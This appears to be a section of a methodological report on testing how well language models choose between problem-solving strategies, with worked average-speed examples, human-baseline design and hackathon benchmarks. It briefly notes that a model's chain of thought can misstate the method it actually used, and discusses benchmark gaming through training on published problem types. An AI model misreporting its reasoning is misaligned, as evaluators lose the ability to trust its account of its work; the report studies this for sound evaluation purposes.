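Suppose researchers use this method to test a model on the average-speed problems. In type A, the car drives for equal times, and in type B it drives equal distances. Half the problems are of each type. The no-choice conditions give the shares of right answers and the costs in the table, where one unit of cost might be 100 tokens. The researchers weigh reward against cost as Lieder and Griffiths do, taking 0.01 off the value of an answer for each unit of cost:

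value = share right − 0.01 × cost

| Type | Strategy | Share right | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Algebra | 0.95 | 10 | 0.85 |
| A | Shortcut | 0.95 | 2 | 0.93 |
| B | Algebra | 0.90 | 10 | 0.80 |
| B | Shortcut | 0.20 | 2 | 0.18 |

The shortcut sometimes gives the right answer on type B problems because the answers are rounded to whole numbers. With speeds of 60 and 64 km/h, for instance, the true average is 61.9, which rounds to the shortcut's answer of 62.

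An ideal chooser would use the shortcut on type A and algebra on type B, for an average value of (0.93 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.865. The next table compares this with other ways of choosing.

| How the model chooses | Share right | Average cost | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal choice | 0.925 | 6 | 0.865 |
| Always algebra | 0.925 | 10 | 0.825 |
| Shortcut on 90% of type A and 20% of type B | 0.855 | 5.6 | 0.799 |
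| At random | 0.750 | 6 | 0.690 |
| Always the shortcut | 0.575 | 2 | 0.555 |

The ideal chooser and the model that always uses algebra get the same share of answers right, so only the cost distinguishes them.

The model in the third row picks the better strategy 85% of the time, yet it does worse than the model that always uses algebra, because using algebra on type A loses only 0.08 while using the shortcut on type B loses 0.62. A selection score should therefore measure how much value a model loses compared with ideal choice, rather than how often it chooses correctly. That loss is 0.066 for the model in the third row and 0.040 for the one that always uses algebra.

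The result also depends on the penalty for each unit of resources used. If the penalty were above 0.0875, the shortcut would be the better strategy even on type B, and the solver would have no reason to switch strategies. Researchers should therefore set the penalty before the test, tell the solver what it is, and check whether the ranking of models changes at other penalties.

Detecting small differences requires many problems. With 100 problems, chance alone could easily move a share of 0.925 up or down by about 0.05, which is more than the 0.04 between ideal choice and always using algebra. Noise also inflates the estimate for ideal choice, because a strategy can look best in the no-choice conditions partly through luck. To avoid this, researchers can use half the data to identify the best strategy for each type of problem and the other half to estimate its value.

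### Whether a model uses the strategy it is given

The method assumes that solvers follow the no-choice instructions. This is doubtful for models, since Phi-4 often didn't use the strategies in Zhang and colleagues' prompts. Suppose the model in the example is told to use the shortcut on type B but uses algebra in 30% of its attempts. Its measured success rate would be 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.41, about twice the shortcut's true rate of 0.20.

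The chain of thought can help researchers check which method a model used, but it can misrepresent that method, and the answer is sometimes better evidence. When the car drives 120 km at each speed, a model that answers 48 almost certainly didn't just average the speeds, even if it wrote that it did. On Type A problems, both strategies give 50, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used, though the number of tokens may offer a clue. Designers should therefore include problems on which each strategy leads to a different answer, even if one of the answers is wrong.

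Researchers can also restrict what the solver can do. They can remove a code tool to prevent exhaustive search, or ask for the total time before the answer to encourage algebra. But such restrictions may make a strategy harder to carry out than usual.

Excluding every attempt that broke the instructions could introduce a new bias, because a model may abandon a strategy on just those problems where it detects that the strategy is failing. It is safer to report results both for all attempts and for those that followed the instructions, along with the number that did. If few attempts used the assigned strategy, the test can't measure how well that strategy works for the model.

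### Comparing models with people

Small changes in procedure can decide whether a model appears to beat people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reports on 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two of the benchmarks had no human baseline, and another 28 had a human score but no reported number of participants.

Kang and colleagues then tested 153 people under different conditions. In the main online study, people got 67% of the questions right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. They got 81% right when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score but only 6 beat the second. On questions that originally had more than two options, restoring the full set lowered people's scores by 16 to 21 percentage points.

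The conditions of a flexibility test can change which strategy is best. Algebra takes more effort without pen and paper, so a shortcut may be a better choice for a person who has neither than for a model that can write everything down.

#### Whom to test

DeepMind's protocol samples adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a sensible default, but people can choose only between strategies they know. Someone who never learned to calculate an average speed may use the shortcut because they know no other method. Researchers should therefore test which strategies people know as well as which they choose, and report results separately for people with different training.

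*AwarenessBench* (2026) describes a human baseline of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. With groups this small, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in individual scores would make each group's average uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

#### Instructions, tools and practice

People and models should get the same instructions. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, both read the same text, and the only difference was that people responded by clicking buttons while models wrote structured text. Seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios. Having several people judge each scenario works well for measuring how people respond to it, but a test of strategy selection also needs each person to solve many problems, because you can't tell from one answer whether someone adapts.

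Studies differ on which tools people may use. *AwarenessBench* allowed pen and paper, calculators and dictionaries, but no search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes 424 people who could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely only on AI. The second kind of baseline helps measure what people can do with AI, but it shouldn't be used to compare a model with people, because part of the human score may come from another model.

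People and models should also get equal practice. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) warns that a single worked example can greatly change a model's behaviour, and probably a person's too. Researchers can give both the same examples and include some kinds of problem that are new to both, though they cannot equalise everything a person learned at school with everything a model learned in training.

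#### Motivation

People who are bored or in a hurry may choose a quick strategy for reasons unrelated to the problem. Attention checks catch only the most careless participants. In the study that allowed AI tools, 4 of the 424 people failed the checks.

How people are paid affects which strategy is worth using. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) recommends deciding first what behaviour to encourage, then setting a base rate and any bonus to match. *AwarenessBench* paid $70 for up to five hours' work that passed its quality checks. A flat payment like this gives people little reason to spend extra time on a more accurate method. In the worked example, a bonus of £1 for each right answer, minus 1p for each unit of cost, would reward people for what the score measures. The model's prompt should state the same rule.

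#### Individuals and groups

A group score such as the 100% that people scored on ARC-AGI-2 is easy to reach. If ten people each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, at least two of them will solve it 98.9% of the time.

A fair comparison of repertoire matches one person with one model, or a group of people with a group of different models. Selection should be scored for each individual, because a group's average can look well adapted even if no member ever changes strategy.

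*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires most of the details readers need to judge a human baseline. These include the number of people, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. A report on a test of flexibility should also give the order of the problems and the instructions for each strategy.

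### Comparing costs

Human effort is measured in time and model effort in tokens, actions or money, and no way of converting between them is neutral. A model can write thousands of tokens in the time a person takes to read a question, so comparing minutes usually favours the model. Comparing the number of actions in a game leaves out how long each player thought. Money allows a direct comparison, but prices can change even when the way a model solves problems does not.

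Systems can differ far more in cost than in score. The 2025 ARC-AGI-2 winner scored 24% and, according to ARC Prize, cost $0.20 per puzzle. Case and Danger estimate that their program, which scored 13% on a different set of puzzles, costs $0.000035 per puzzle, less than a 5,000th as much.

Researchers can score strategy selection without converting minutes into tokens. They can use the no-choice conditions to measure how much effort each strategy takes each solver, and then score how close the solver's choices come to the best choices for that solver. Algebra may take a person five times as long as the shortcut but take a model only a few more tokens. The model then gains less from the shortcut, so it shouldn't lose many marks for avoiding it.

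A fixed budget is another way to make scores reflect the time or tokens a solver uses. In the worked example, choosing the ideal method for each of 100 problems takes 600 units, while using algebra on all of them takes 1,000. With a budget of 600 units, the ideal chooser would finish and get about 92 or 93 right. The model that always uses algebra would get through only 60 problems and get about 55 or 56 right. Researchers could give each person a time limit and each model a token limit, based on how much time or how many tokens that solver needs for each method. But a budget also tests planning, because a solver must notice early that it can't use the slow method every time.

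### What the Kaggle hackathon produced

In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, launched a hackathon to build benchmarks of cognitive abilities, with $200,000 in prizes. Burnell and colleagues invited entries in five areas where they thought good tests were most lacking, including executive functions.

One winner in the executive-functions track was Turn Bench, which its co-author describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. It has two sets of games. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, which may make a different strategy better. In the other, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which, and either those strengths or the opponent's behaviour may change.

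Some models noticed the change of goal but didn't switch. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. A benchmark that tested only whether the model had noticed the problem would have passed it. In another game, Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn but used more turns to confirm that the alternatives were worse. The strengths reversed soon after it committed to a choice, and it didn't explore again.

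The games were expensive to run because each could last more than 20 turns, and there were 100 scenarios for each of eight variants. To save money, the designers counted a farm game as won once the model had switched to the right strategy. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the model would have carried out the strategy correctly, but it is a cleaner measure of strategy selection. The only human evidence comes from five testers, who found the battle games easy. The co-author also acknowledges that the designers didn't show that scores stay consistent under different prompts or predict performance in real work.

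*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in the track. Models had to schedule employees' shifts, and software calculated the best possible schedule for comparison, which allowed a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. The average score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. The test shows where planning starts to fail, but a good schedule doesn't reveal how the model found it.

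*ExProf-Bench* (gedp) tested 33 models on 150 items. Fixed programs marked the answers, which avoids the errors that language models make as judges but limits the test to answers a program can check.

The hackathon therefore produced at least one useful test of switching. But the designs as described don't separately measure how well each strategy works for a model, so they can't show how close the model's choices are to the best ones it could make.

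*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a follow-up that Google DeepMind launched in November. The follow-up has 544 prompts and tests whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. Repeated runs matter for flexibility too. A model with a 90% chance of choosing the right strategy on each independent run would choose it in all five of five runs only 59% of the time.

### A profile or a single score

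A single score is convenient for ranking models, but results from the scheduling benchmark show what it can hide:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Claude comes last of these four on average but second on the largest problems. The average would mislead someone with a large workforce to schedule.

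A flexibility profile would list the number of valid strategies, the value lost through poor choices, the success rate after a first method fails, and the cost. If researchers also want a single number, the average value in the worked example is reasonable because it has a clear meaning. It shouldn't replace the profile, because it mixes good choices with good execution.

Researchers also need to check that the parts of the profile measure what their names suggest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same ability should give related results (*convergent validity*), and they should be less closely related to tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If models that choose well on speed problems also choose well in card games, that is evidence of a shared ability to choose. But if selection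 scores follow general accuracy just as closely, the test may only measure how strong a model is in general.

An easier check is to run simple programs whose behaviour the designers already know. One could always use algebra, another could choose a method at random, and a third could always choose the best method. If the benchmark doesn't rank them in the expected order, its scores for language models aren't trustworthy either.

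### Training for variety

If a flexibility score only counts strategies, developers could raise it by rewarding a model for using different methods, even if the model gets no better at choosing among them. Training for variety can also make its choices worse. In the worked example, a model trained to alternate between algebra and the shortcut regardless of the problem would average about 0.69, compared with 0.825 if it always used algebra. Measuring the value of a model's unprompted choices therefore gives developers less reason to train for variety alone.

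Developers can still train on the type of problem. After enough examples, a model could learn to use algebra whenever a speed problem mentions equal distances. It would then choose the right method every time on this benchmark without being any better at judging shortcuts elsewhere. Bean and colleagues warn that something similar can happen without intent to cheat, because developers gradually adopt whatever techniques improve their scores on a popular benchmark.

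To detect this, designers need to keep whole types of problem private, such as a card game whose shortcut fails for a different reason. Private versions of the same problems aren't enough, since the learned rule would work on them too. If training raises a model's selection score by 20 points on the published types but only 2 on the private ones, it has mostly learned the published types. If both scores rise by a similar amount, the model has become better at choosing, even if its developers were aiming for a higher score.
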